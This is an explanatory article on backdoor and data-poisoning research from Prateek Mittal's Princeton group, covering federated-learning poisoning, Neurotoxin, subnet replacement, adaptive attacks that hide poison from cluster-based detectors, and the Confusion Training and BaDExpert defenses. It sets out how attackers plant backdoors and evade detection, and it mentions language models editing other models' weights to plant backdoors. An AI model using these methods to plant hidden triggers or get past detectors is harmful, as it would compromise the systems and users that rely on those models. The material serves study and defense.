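# Backdoor attacks and defenses from Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton

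## What a backdoor is, and the researchers' first work on it (2019 to 2022)

A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Backdoors are a practical worry because most organizations gather training data from outside, pay someone else to do the training, or download a finished model. Each of these gives an outsider a chance to influence the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. Starting in 2022, Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton University published a series of papers, with Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie as lead authors, on how backdoors evade detection and how to detect them.

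*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early example with a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers added copies of the training photographs to the training set, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and relabeled the stop signs among these copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting network labeled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user without such a network for comparison would have had little reason to be suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

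Two measures describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, the label the attacker wants. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, write the attacker's two conditions as probabilities. Let f be an honest classifier and g the backdoored one. Let x be a random ordinary input with true label y, let T(x) be the same input with the trigger added, and let t be the target class. Then the attacker wants:

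Pr[g(x) = y] ≈ Pr[f(x) = y]

Pr[g(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t] ≥ τ

The first condition keeps clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. The second requires an attack success rate of at least a threshold τ. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) gives anything above 80% as an example of a high rate. The restriction y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because classifying those as t is correct and so isn't evidence of a backdoor.

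### Who can plant one, and what the defender can inspect

Some attackers only supply training data. In the setting that Qi and colleagues use, such an attacker can alter up to half of a dataset and may know the network's architecture and the training method, but doesn't control the training or the later use of the model. The altered examples are called poison samples. The defender can examine and process the whole dataset and train trial models on it. The defender also has a reserved clean set, a small collection of trustworthy examples. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this set contains 250 to 2,000 images, too few to train an accurate model.

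An attacker may instead take part in the training. In federated learning, many devices train one model together. The data stays on each device, which sends a central server only an update, a proposed change to the model's weights. Because the arrangement is meant to protect privacy, the server's operator cannot see the data or what happens on each device. The operator can at most test the updates, and sometimes cannot test them individually.

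Someone who supplies a finished model controls all of its training and can even set weights by hand. The recipient has the weights and can run or retrain the model, but has no training data to search. In the case Xie and colleagues consider, the defender has only a small reserved set of clean data and does not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. The obvious check is accuracy on held-out examples, but a backdoored model can pass it because it performs normally on clean inputs.

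Finally, an attacker may be able to alter the stored weights of a model that had no backdoor when its makers tested it. Inspecting the training data will not reveal this backdoor, because the data are clean, and the earlier tests were run on different weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that such backdoors can survive model compression and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The defender can still compare the stored weights with a trusted copy, examine the altered model, or monitor its inputs.

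### A single dishonest participant

Mittal is a professor of electrical and computer engineering. Princeton Engineering's profile *Prateek Mittal* lists network security and privacy-enhancing technologies among his interests. Federated learning involves both. In the Princeton podcast *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*, Mittal described it to Nathans as a privacy technology with a new weakness, because a participant can send back a compromised model.

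The work behind that remark was by Arjun Bhagoji, then Mittal's graduate student, with Mittal and two researchers at IBM. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, asked what one malicious participant could do. In each round the server sends out the current weights w, device i returns an update δᵢ, and the server computes

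new w = w + Σ αᵢδᵢ

where the shares αᵢ add up to 1. With ten equal devices, the attacker's update counts for a tenth, and the other nine devices work against it. The remedy was to multiply the malicious update by 1/α, in this case by 10, so that averaging shrinks it back to the size the attacker wanted. In most of the experiments the goal was to have a single chosen image misclassified, for instance a sandal as a sneaker. After the third round the shared model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, and it still reached good accuracy on other images.

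A server can easily detect plain boosting with two checks, because the boosted update by itself produces a model with much lower accuracy and its distances from the other updates are unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore alternated between optimizing for the malicious goal and optimizing for ordinary accuracy and inconspicuous weights. The resulting updates passed both checks in almost all rounds. The attack also succeeded against Krum and the coordinate-wise median, two averaging rules meant to tolerate faulty participants. Mislabeling the attacker's own training data, without boosting, was not effective.

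This was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor as defined above, because the attacker chose particular inputs beforehand and left them unaltered, without adding a trigger. In the tests with ten devices, every device, including the malicious one, also took part in every round. On a real network of phones, an attacker might take part in a few rounds and never return.

### Neurotoxin: backdoors that outlast the attacker

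Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied that case in *Neurotoxin*. Zhengming Zhang of Southeast University in China and Ashwinee Panda of Princeton were equal first authors, followed by several researchers from Berkeley, with Mittal last. They started from the known problem that backdoors in federated learning fade once the attacker stops sending updates. For example, if a backdoor depends on one weight that the attacker has pushed up, and the honest devices also use that weight for the ordinary task, any of their later updates may push it down again. The backdoor therefore becomes less likely to survive as the rounds continue.

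Neurotoxin avoids the weights that honest devices are likely to change. It relies on the observation that a very small share of the weights accounts for most of the size of a typical update. The attacker uses the server's combined update from the previous round to predict the next one, finds the k% of weights that changed most, and trains the backdoor using only the rest. This adds one line to an existing attack. The share k has to be small (1% worked) because the backdoor becomes hard to learn when too many weights are excluded.

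To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues defined a backdoor's lifespan as the last round after the attacker's departure in which the model still gives the attacker's output on more than 50% of the poisoned test data:

lifespan = max{ r : accuracy on poisoned data in round r > 50% }

Their main task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, the closest of their ten tasks to a phone keyboard. In the example they put first, a standard backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. With Neurotoxin it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Other runs on the same task gave these lifespans:

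| Setting | Rounds with attacker present | Standard attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 devices per round, one malicious | 150 | 56 | 154 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of two to five times in most cases, though it is only about 1.6 and 1.7 times for the two longer triggers in the table. The gain is largest where the standard attack is weakest, as when the trigger is a single common word. Honest users write such a word often, so their updates quickly overwrite whatever the attacker attached to it.

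All these runs already included one defense, a cap on the size of any single update. A server can also add random noise to the weights, which cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the standard attack's from 17 to 13. Noise probably hurt Neurotoxin more because it reaches all weights equally, including the ones that honest users' updates barely change, where Neurotoxin puts the backdoor. Enough noise to keep the standard attack from taking hold might stop Neurotoxin too, and the paper does not rule this out. Secure aggregation, a privacy protocol common in deployed systems, hinders defenses that look for odd individual updates because it prevents the server from viewing them.

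Later experiments support the finding that Neurotoxin slows a backdoor's fading, but they narrow the conditions for this effect and show that the fading doesn't stop. *DOPA* (2025) found Neurotoxin much weaker than originally reported when the attacker took part fewer than ten times, compared with 40 consecutive rounds in the original experiments. When the attacker had a window of 100 rounds, the success rates under two common defenses were consistent with the original figures. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers were removed after 400 rounds. Neurotoxin's backdoor then declined gradually, while a newer attack's backdoor held steady for over 1,000 rounds. It also seems less likely now than in 2022 that honest training will clean a model by itself. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of surveillance systems, concludes that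 honest updates alone cannot remove an embedded backdoor.

### Replacing a narrow slice of the network

Qi and Xie came to backdoors by a different route, through stored weights. Qi finished a first degree at Zhejiang University in June 2021 and then began a doctorate at Princeton under Mittal and Peter Henderson. Xie was also at Zhejiang and moved to Princeton later. As equal first authors, they led *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) with colleagues from Zhejiang and the company Tencent, but without Mittal. The paper describes the subnet replacement attack and was presented in 2022 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. That year, they and Mittal turned to latent separation, the tendency of poison and clean samples to form separate clusters inside a network, in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022).

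An image classifier passes its input through a stack of layers, each with many parallel channels. The attacker builds a tiny network with the same layers but usually only one channel in each, and trains it to output about 0 on ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, on images with the trigger. This subnet then takes the place of an equally narrow slice of the full network. The attacker sets the connections between the slice and its neighbors to zero, so that neither disturbs the other, and links the subnet's output to the score for the target class. If f_t(x) is the original score for that class and s(x) is the subnet's output, the new score is roughly

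f_t(x) + s(x)

The second term is close to zero when the trigger is absent, so the prediction usually stays the same. Adding the trigger raises the target class's score by about 20 points, which makes the model predict that class.

The attacker needs to know the network's architecture (how its layers and channels are arranged) but not its weights. Earlier attacks on stored weights required analyzing each victim network to find which weights to change. This attack can use almost any slice of the network, because large networks have spare capacity, and one subnet fits every network with the same architecture. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes large language models planting backdoors by directly editing another model's weights.

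The attack's best result across ten networks was on CIFAR-10 with the 16-layer network VGG-16, where it reached 100% success and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, from 94.00% to 93.98%. The median loss was 0.24 points, and even the worst was only 0.74. An earlier version, *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), written before Xie joined, averaged 96.01% success with a loss of 0.31 points.

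Smaller or narrower networks lose more accuracy. The median loss on the compact MobileNet-V2 was 9.37 points, and one of ten ResNet-110 networks dropped from 93.33% to 27.88%. A user would immediately notice a drop that large, so the attack fails the first condition in that case. The attacker picks the slice without knowing how much the network depends on it.

This attack adds no poison samples to the training data, so searching the data can't detect it. Qi and colleagues also ran defenses on the altered network itself. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a model's behavior, recovered the trigger from a network backdoored through its data. From the network with the replaced subnet, it produced large patterns resembling the target class, a bird, possibly because the subnet is so small that the rest of the network obscures its signal. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons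 that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains the network, cut the data-poisoning backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% but left the subnet backdoor's at 99.03%. STRIP, which tests each input as it arrives, did better, catching 89.25% of images with a simple patch trigger while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Its detection rate was much lower with other triggers, such as a photo filter over the whole image.

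## Showing that poisoned data need not leave a visible cluster (2022)

An attacker who tampers only with training data leaves the altered examples in the dataset, where a defender can search for them. The best-known search methods examine each input's latent representation, the vector of numbers a classifier computes just before its final prediction layer (64 numbers in ResNet-20, a small image network). The representations of images in one class are normally close together, but in a backdoored network, those of images labeled as the target class tend to split into a clean cluster and a poisoned one. This latent separation appeared with so many attacks that a family of defenses assumed it would occur.

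Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether poisoned samples must form a separate cluster in a network's latent space. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, and the final version was presented at ICLR in 2023. The paper starts from two informal explanations for the clusters. First, suppose a picture of a truck carries a trigger and the false label "airplane". Everything in the picture except the trigger points to "truck", so the network can fit the label only by giving the trigger a signal strong enough to outweigh the rest. Clean images lack that signal, so it pushes the poisoned samples away from the real airplanes. Second, the trigger offers a shortcut. The rule "trigger means airplane" is far simpler than recognizing airplanes and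 almost unrelated to it, so the network learns two separate tasks, and nothing in training pushes it to represent their examples alike.

### Four detectors that look for the cluster

The four detectors that Qi and colleagues tested first train a network on the suspect data as usual, so the network learns the backdoor too. They then examine its representations of the data class by class.

Spectral Signatures is the oldest. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, presented the trace it looks for as a property of "all known backdoor attacks". For each class, the defender computes the average representation r̄ and the direction v along which the representations vary most. Each image x with representation r(x) then gets an outlier score:

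score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

A group of poison samples far from the rest stretches the class in its own direction, so v tends to point toward that group and its members score highest. The defender removes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poison samples, and trains a new network on the rest. The same calculation fails on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much, and it works only after the network has amplified the trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense for federated learning, still uses a version of this score.

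Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the share of poison samples in the class, let μ stand for the average of each group, and let σ² be an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. Removing the highest scorers reliably separates the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The gap has to be wider when the share of poison is smaller. With 5,000 clean images, the formula requires a gap of about 14σ for 150 poison samples and 6σ for 1,000. The constant is loose, and detection can succeed even when the condition fails, but the formula shows why an attacker would want to use few samples.

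Activation Clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), compresses the representations to fewer dimensions and splits each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two groups even when no data is poisoned, so the defender has to compare their sizes. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one splits into a small group and a large one. In their tests, the Princeton researchers removed any group smaller than 35% of its class.

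SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), uses a small set of clean images to estimate how representations normally vary, then tests whether a class is better described as two groups than as one. SPECTRE (2021) refines Spectral Signatures with robust statistics, which a few outliers cannot distort much. It removes images only from the class with the most abnormal score.

Earlier work had hinted that the cluster might not always appear. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported that Spectral Signatures found no poison in most test cases, even though the defender knew which class to search. Other researchers had deliberately removed the separation, but their attackers controlled the whole training process. Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker who could alter only a few training examples could do the same.

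### Correct labels and weaker triggers

Their attack adds the trigger to a set of training images and gives only some of them the false label. The rest keep their correct labels. If η is the share that stays correct, and y and t are again the true label and the target class, then

label = t with probability 1 − η, and y with probability η

Both explanations for the cluster apply less when the correctly labeled images are included. A network that treats the trigger as decisive will misclassify these images, and so will one that learns "trigger means airplane" as a shortcut. To fit all the labels, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each picture, which keeps the poison samples' representations closer to those of ordinary images.

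Training on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger weakens the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensate by using faint, partial triggers in training and the full trigger only at test time, so that the test trigger is stronger than any that appeared with a correct label. They also vary the training triggers from image to image, so that the poison samples scatter instead of clustering.

Adaptive-Blend applies this to the existing Blend attack, which overlays a faint picture T on an image x:

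x′ = (1 − α)x + αT

The ordinary attack blends in the overlay at an opacity of α = 0.2 in both training and testing. Adaptive-Blend lowers α to 0.15 in training, cuts the overlay into 16 pieces and applies a random half of them to each image it alters. Half of these images keep their correct labels. At test time, it applies the whole overlay at 0.2. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. It adds one partly transparent patch to each training image it alters, and two thirds of these images keep their correct labels. At test time, the attacker activates the backdoor with two opaque patches at once.

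On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend used 150 mislabeled and 150 correctly labeled images, while Adaptive-Patch used 150 mislabeled and 300 correctly labeled images. The ordinary Blend attack used 150 mislabeled images. The detection figures below cover only mislabeled samples, and all figures are averages of three runs with ResNet-20.

| | Ordinary Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
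| Attack success without a defense | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Clean accuracy without a defense | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| Share removed, Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Share removed, Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Share removed, SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Share removed, SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

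The two rows for SPECTRE show the clearest contrast. SPECTRE removed about 145 of the 150 poison samples in the ordinary attack, and the few that remained were not enough to plant a working backdoor. With Adaptive-Blend it removed about 10, and the retrained network was nearly as vulnerable as before. The tests favored the detector because its removal rule used the true number of poison samples. Qi and colleagues also trained networks with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops) and reported whichever result was better for the defense.

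The zeros for Activation Clustering and SCAn are weaker evidence, since both also missed the ordinary Blend attack at this low poisoning rate. The patch attacks allow a better comparison, because Qi and colleagues also ran a version with the same patches as Adaptive-Patch but without the correctly labeled images. SCAn removed 92.0% of the poison samples in that version, and SPECTRE removed 94.7%. Adding the correctly labeled images brought both figures to zero.

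Further tests with Adaptive-Blend and SPECTRE show that neither half of the design is enough alone:

| Version | Attack success | Share SPECTRE removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, varied triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Correct labels only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Adding more correctly labeled images hides the backdoor better, up to a point, but weakens it. With 50 of them, SPECTRE still removed 45.3% of the poisoned samples. With 200 it removed none, and the attack succeeded 74.1% of the time without a defense. With 450 the success rate fell to 56.5%, and the backdoor was no better hidden. Using less poison is not a substitute, because SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the poisoned samples from an ordinary Blend attack that used only 50.

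### How far the result reaches

The attacks are both effective and hard to detect only within a limited range of poisoned sample counts. With 50 mislabeled samples, Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time. At around 1,000, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger was then common enough for the network to learn a strong signal despite the correctly labeled samples that also contained it. Qi and colleagues also still found some separation between poisoned and clean samples when they used the true poison labels to fit the best boundary between them, though much less than for ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better detector might find the separation without them.

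The result carried over to larger images. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the ordinary Blend attack's poison samples but none of Adaptive-Blend's. Results varied more when the network changed. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poison samples from both adaptive attacks, while the three other detectors removed none.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* introduced a different kind of detector called Confusion Training. In that paper, Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, while their ResNet-20 has 270,000. They also tested on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The table gives the share of poison samples that each detector caught.

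| Dataset and attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary Blend | 91.8% | 65.6% | 93.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 77.8% |
| GTSRB, ordinary Blend | 93.7% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

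On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE now defeated both adaptive attacks. After cleaning and retraining, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 3.9% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 1.1%, so catching even 77.8% of the poisoned images was enough. Qi and colleagues attribute part of the change to the network, and their plots show clearer clusters in ResNet-18 than in ResNet-20. The removal rule probably helped too, because it discarded more images, including 2.0% of the clean ones, compared with 0.5% in the first tests.

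On GTSRB, SPECTRE with the same network caught nothing, and Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 93.4% of the time after cleaning. This may partly be because SPECTRE searches only one class, so it misses all the poison if it picks the wrong one. That seems to have happened on GTSRB with TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from one class. SPECTRE caught none of TaCT's poison samples, while the three other detectors caught at least 98.7%, so the poison had formed a detectable cluster. But Activation Clustering and SCAn also caught none of the poison from the adaptive attacks, although they caught over 95% of it from the ordinary Blend attack on the same data. Spectral Signatures caught some, but it also discarded 17.9% of the clean images for one adaptive attack and 25.4% for the other.

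The 2022 result is a sound counterexample to the general assumption that poisoned data leaves a visible cluster, but its method does not hide poison in every setting. The attacker cannot be sure which network the defender will use to search for the cluster. The defender is in a worse position, because whether the cluster appears depends on the attack, the amount of poison, the dataset and the network, and the defender does not know the first two. A defender who finds a suspicious cluster still has good reason to remove it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

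### Why every detector has to assume something

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) at MIT, including Mądry, one of the inventors of Spectral Signatures, argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the attack or the data. In one of their examples, an attacker pastes hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and leaves every label correct. The network learns to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to another picture pushes the prediction toward "cat". In another example, the dataset is unmodified, but adding a tennis ball to a test image is enough to make the network predict "tennis ball" because of how that class happens to look in ImageNet. Nothing in the data distinguishes a planted pattern from a natural one that works the same way. A detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about what clean data or backdoors look like,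 and an attacker can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues cite the Princeton attack as the example of violating the latent separation assumption.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on images with a given feature when the training set contains k such images. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

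This assumption is harder for an attacker to get around because it follows from what a backdoor must do. A network trained without poison should do badly on trigger-carrying images with false labels, and one trained with all the poison should do well, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between, but not necessarily where the defender measures it. In one of eight test setups, half of the poison was enough to establish the backdoor fully, and the measured strength was close to zero until the researchers switched to smaller training subsets. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each experiment involved training 100,000 models. None of the eight setups used Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, which would be a hard test because their correctly labeled images weaken the trigger's effect during training.

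A more recent defense uses clusters again. In *CSC* (April 2026), Shi, Guo and colleagues report that poison samples form isolated clusters early in training, when the network has learned little besides the trigger. Their defense examines the representations after each of the first ten passes through the data. It groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without needing their number in advance, and treats unusual clusters outside the largest one as poison. After normal training, the defender moves the flagged images to a new dummy class and retrains only the final layer. The network then assigns images with the trigger to the dummy class instead of the attacker's target.

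Shi and colleagues tested CSC against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. CSC found 84.6% of the poison samples, compared with more than 94% for each of the nine other attacks, and attack success fell from 90.29% to 0.0%. The result is strong, but this version of the attack may have been easier to detect than the Princeton one. Activation Clustering caught 81.2% of the poison samples in this test and none in either Princeton test. A larger number of poison samples could explain the difference, but Shi and colleagues do not state how many they used. They ran Adaptive-Blend only on CIFAR-10, although their experiments with other attacks included GTSRB, where SPECTRE had failed. They did not test Adaptive-Patch or an attack designed to keep clusters from forming during those first ten passes.

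## Two defenses, one for training data and one for a finished model (2022 to 2023)

An attacker can suppress the clusters that ordinary training produces, so the Princeton group's next two defenses change the training itself. Both retrain a network on images with deliberately wrong labels, so that it loses its normal accuracy but keeps the backdoor. Confusion Training, presented at USENIX Security in 2023, searches a dataset for poison samples. BaDExpert, from the same year, is for someone who has only a finished model.

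### Training a network to expose the poison

Qi and colleagues argue that earlier detectors wasted an advantage that defenders have. The attacker cannot interfere after handing over the dataset, while the defender can alter the data, choose the network and train it in any way. Yet most detectors rely on ordinary training, as the attacker expects. A network used for detection only needs to treat poisoned and clean samples differently, so it doesn't have to be accurate.

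They also put this as an optimization problem. Let A be the training method and ξ the rule that flags samples. Let TPR be the share of poison samples caught, FPR the share of clean samples wrongly flagged, and ε the largest FPR the defender will accept. Earlier detectors keep A fixed as ordinary training and search only for the best rule. The proposal is to search for both:

maximize TPR(ξ, A) over ξ and A, subject to FPR(ξ, A) ≤ ε

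The best result of this wider search cannot be worse than ordinary training, because ordinary training is still one of the options. But this is true by definition and doesn't help in choosing a training method.

Confusion Training is their suggestion. The defender first trains a network on the suspect dataset as usual, so the network learns the ordinary task and any backdoor. Training then continues with two batches at each step: one from the suspect dataset with its labels as given, and one from the reserved clean set with random wrong labels. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

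loss = [ℓ(f(X), Y) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(f(X′), Y*)] / λ

Here ℓ measures how badly the network f's predictions fit the labels. X and Y are the suspect images and their labels, and X′ and Y* are the clean images and their wrong labels. The weight λ − 1 is greater than 1. If λ were 10, the mislabeled batch would count nine times as much as the suspect one.

Suppose the suspect dataset contains ordinary cats, along with trucks that carry a trigger and the false label "airplane". The mislabeled batches contain cats labeled "ship" or "frog", which break the network's link between a cat's appearance and the label "cat". None of these images carries the trigger, so the link between the trigger and "airplane" stays largely intact. At the end, the defender runs every suspect sample through the network and flags those for which it still predicts the given label.

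The wrong labels have to change at every step because a large network could memorize a fixed set of them, along with every label in the suspect dataset. It would then predict all the suspect labels correctly, and the defender would flag the whole dataset. The random draw also excludes each image's true label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below chance (10% with ten classes), so fewer clean samples match their labels by luck. The defender doesn't need to label the reserved images by hand because the normally trained network's predictions are accurate enough.

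In practice, the defender runs several rounds. After each one, the defender removes the samples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, from the suspect data. This raises the share of poison in the remaining data, which strengthens the backdoor and further reduces the network's accuracy on the ordinary task.

### What Confusion Training caught, and what it needs

With ResNet-18 and 2,000 reserved images, Confusion Training caught at least 94.2% of the poison samples in all 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and all 9 on GTSRB. The lowest rate was for Adaptive-Patch on GTSRB, where SPECTRE had caught none. Networks retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 5% in every case. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, the method flagged 2.2% of the images, and the retrained network's accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 94.1% without the defense.

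The method also worked on a larger image dataset and on data for malware detection. On the full ImageNet training set of 1.3 million photographs, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three standard attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues then trained a much larger network, a vision transformer, on the data that the small ResNet-18 had cleaned, and the attacks never succeeded against it. On Ember, a collection of 600,000 descriptions of program files for training malware detectors, the defense cut the success rates of two attacks from 84.0% and 62.1% to zero.

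It depends heavily on the reserved clean set. The table compares the standard 2,000 images with 250, on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poison caught, 2,000 images | Poison caught, 250 images | Clean data wrongly flagged, 2,000 images | Clean data wrongly flagged, 250 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blend | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% | 92.7% | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 96.0% | 84.3% | 2.8% | 17.2% |

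A smaller set represents the clean data less well, so the network keeps more of its normal accuracy and still predicts the labels of more clean samples. The damage was limited, because networks retrained on the remaining data still reached at least 91.7% accuracy and the attacks succeeded at most 5.2% of the time. Losing a fifth of the data would matter more for a small dataset.

The defense also depends on the choice of network. ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 gave stable results, but VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 often failed. Qi and colleagues attribute this to both being harder to train, since VGG-16 lacks the shortcut connections between layers that ResNets have and DenseNet-121 is very deep. This is a modest restriction because the defender can clean the data with one network and then train another on the cleaned data.

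A more basic limit is that Confusion Training assumes a network can still learn the backdoor after losing the ordinary task. Qi and colleagues tested two attacks that challenge this assumption. In the first, the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one, so the network has to recognize the image before it can give the attacker's answer. Confusion Training detected 86.6% of the poisoned samples. In the second, the trigger is a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern, and Confusion Training detected 83.6%. Retraining still reduced the attacks' success rates to 5.7% and 7.2%, respectively.

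### Where outside tests found it to fail

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that the Narcissus attack breaks this assumption. Narcissus alters only 0.05% of the training images, 25 in CIFAR-10, and leaves their labels correct. Its trigger is faint noise, optimized so that a network treats it much like the natural features of the target class. Disrupting the network's ability to do the ordinary task therefore also disrupts its response to the trigger. Confusion Training detected none of the 25 images, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time after retraining.

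Confusion Training also failed when very large amounts of the data were poisoned. When half the dataset was poisoned, it missed all 25,000 altered images in both attacks tested. At 20%, it worked against BadNets but missed 3,659 of the 10,000 Blend images. Pan and colleagues suspect that its settings suit only small amounts of poison. Narcissus is the more serious problem, because an attacker is far more likely to slip 25 images into a dataset than to control half of it.

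Their results also show that a high detection rate may not be enough. In a Blend attack with 2,500 poison samples, Confusion Training caught 98.1%, but the few dozen left over still gave the attacker a 31.3% success rate. They also object, mistakenly, that the method needs at least 2,000 labeled clean images. Qi and colleagues used unlabeled ones and tested as few as 250. The suspect dataset does need labels, so the method cannot clean the unlabeled collections that many networks are now first trained on.

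A second group confirmed that Confusion Training is weak against Narcissus. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, from the 2025 NDSS security conference, Gao, Peng and colleagues measured a detection rate of 12%, or three images out of 25. The rate was 96.8% against a backdoor that works only on images from one class. On an unpoisoned dataset, Confusion Training wrongly flagged 6.59% of the images. The original paper reported a lower figure of 2.2% for that last test, though Gao and colleagues say it did not include one.

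Gao and colleagues object mainly to the reserved clean set, because a company that buys data from many contributors and resells it may have no images it can trust. Their method, Telltale, needs no clean set. It records how the loss on each sample changes late in training, converts these curves into frequencies and looks for clusters. Telltale caught about 96% of the Narcissus images and flagged 1.24% of an unpoisoned dataset. Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, also handled Narcissus, but in Gao and colleagues' test it flagged 37% of the unpoisoned data, which would make it hard to use on the many datasets that nobody has attacked.

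### Isolating the backdoor in a finished model

Gao and colleagues advise users of safety-critical systems to train their own models, because an attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor better. Many organizations can't train their own, and Confusion Training can't help them with a downloaded model. BaDExpert leaves a downloaded model unchanged and checks each input as it arrives.

Defenses that reconstruct the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, have to assume what it looks like, usually a small patch, and they tend to fail when it covers the whole image. Xie and colleagues avoid this assumption by isolating the behavior the trigger causes. The defender makes two copies of the suspect model and fine-tunes both on the reserved clean images.

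One copy of the model becomes the "backdoor expert". It is fine-tuned on mislabeled images, each given the label of the next class in the list. The changes to the weights have to be small, so the fine-tuning makes a single pass through the images with a learning rate of 0.0001. On CIFAR-10, this typically lowered clean accuracy by about 50 percentage points and left attack success almost unchanged. A learning rate of 0.001 destroyed both clean accuracy and attack success.

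The backdoor probably survives because the fine-tuning images contain no trigger. The wrong labels contradict what the network learned about cats and trucks, but not the rule that links the trigger to the target class. The network forgets that rule too, but more slowly, so the defender has to stop fine-tuning early. Xie and colleagues cite an analysis in the Confusion Training paper, where a simple linear model forgets clean samples faster than poison samples. Deep networks are far more complex, so the main support for the idea is that the same pattern appeared with all 12 attacks they tried.

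The other copy trains on the same images with correct labels and a much higher learning rate. This weakens the backdoor and keeps most of the normal skill, so it can be called the repaired copy. For an input x, let y be the suspect model's prediction. The score compares how confident the two copies are in that same answer:

score(x) = (repaired copy's confidence in y) / (backdoor expert's confidence in y)

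The filter rejects the input if the score is at or below a threshold.

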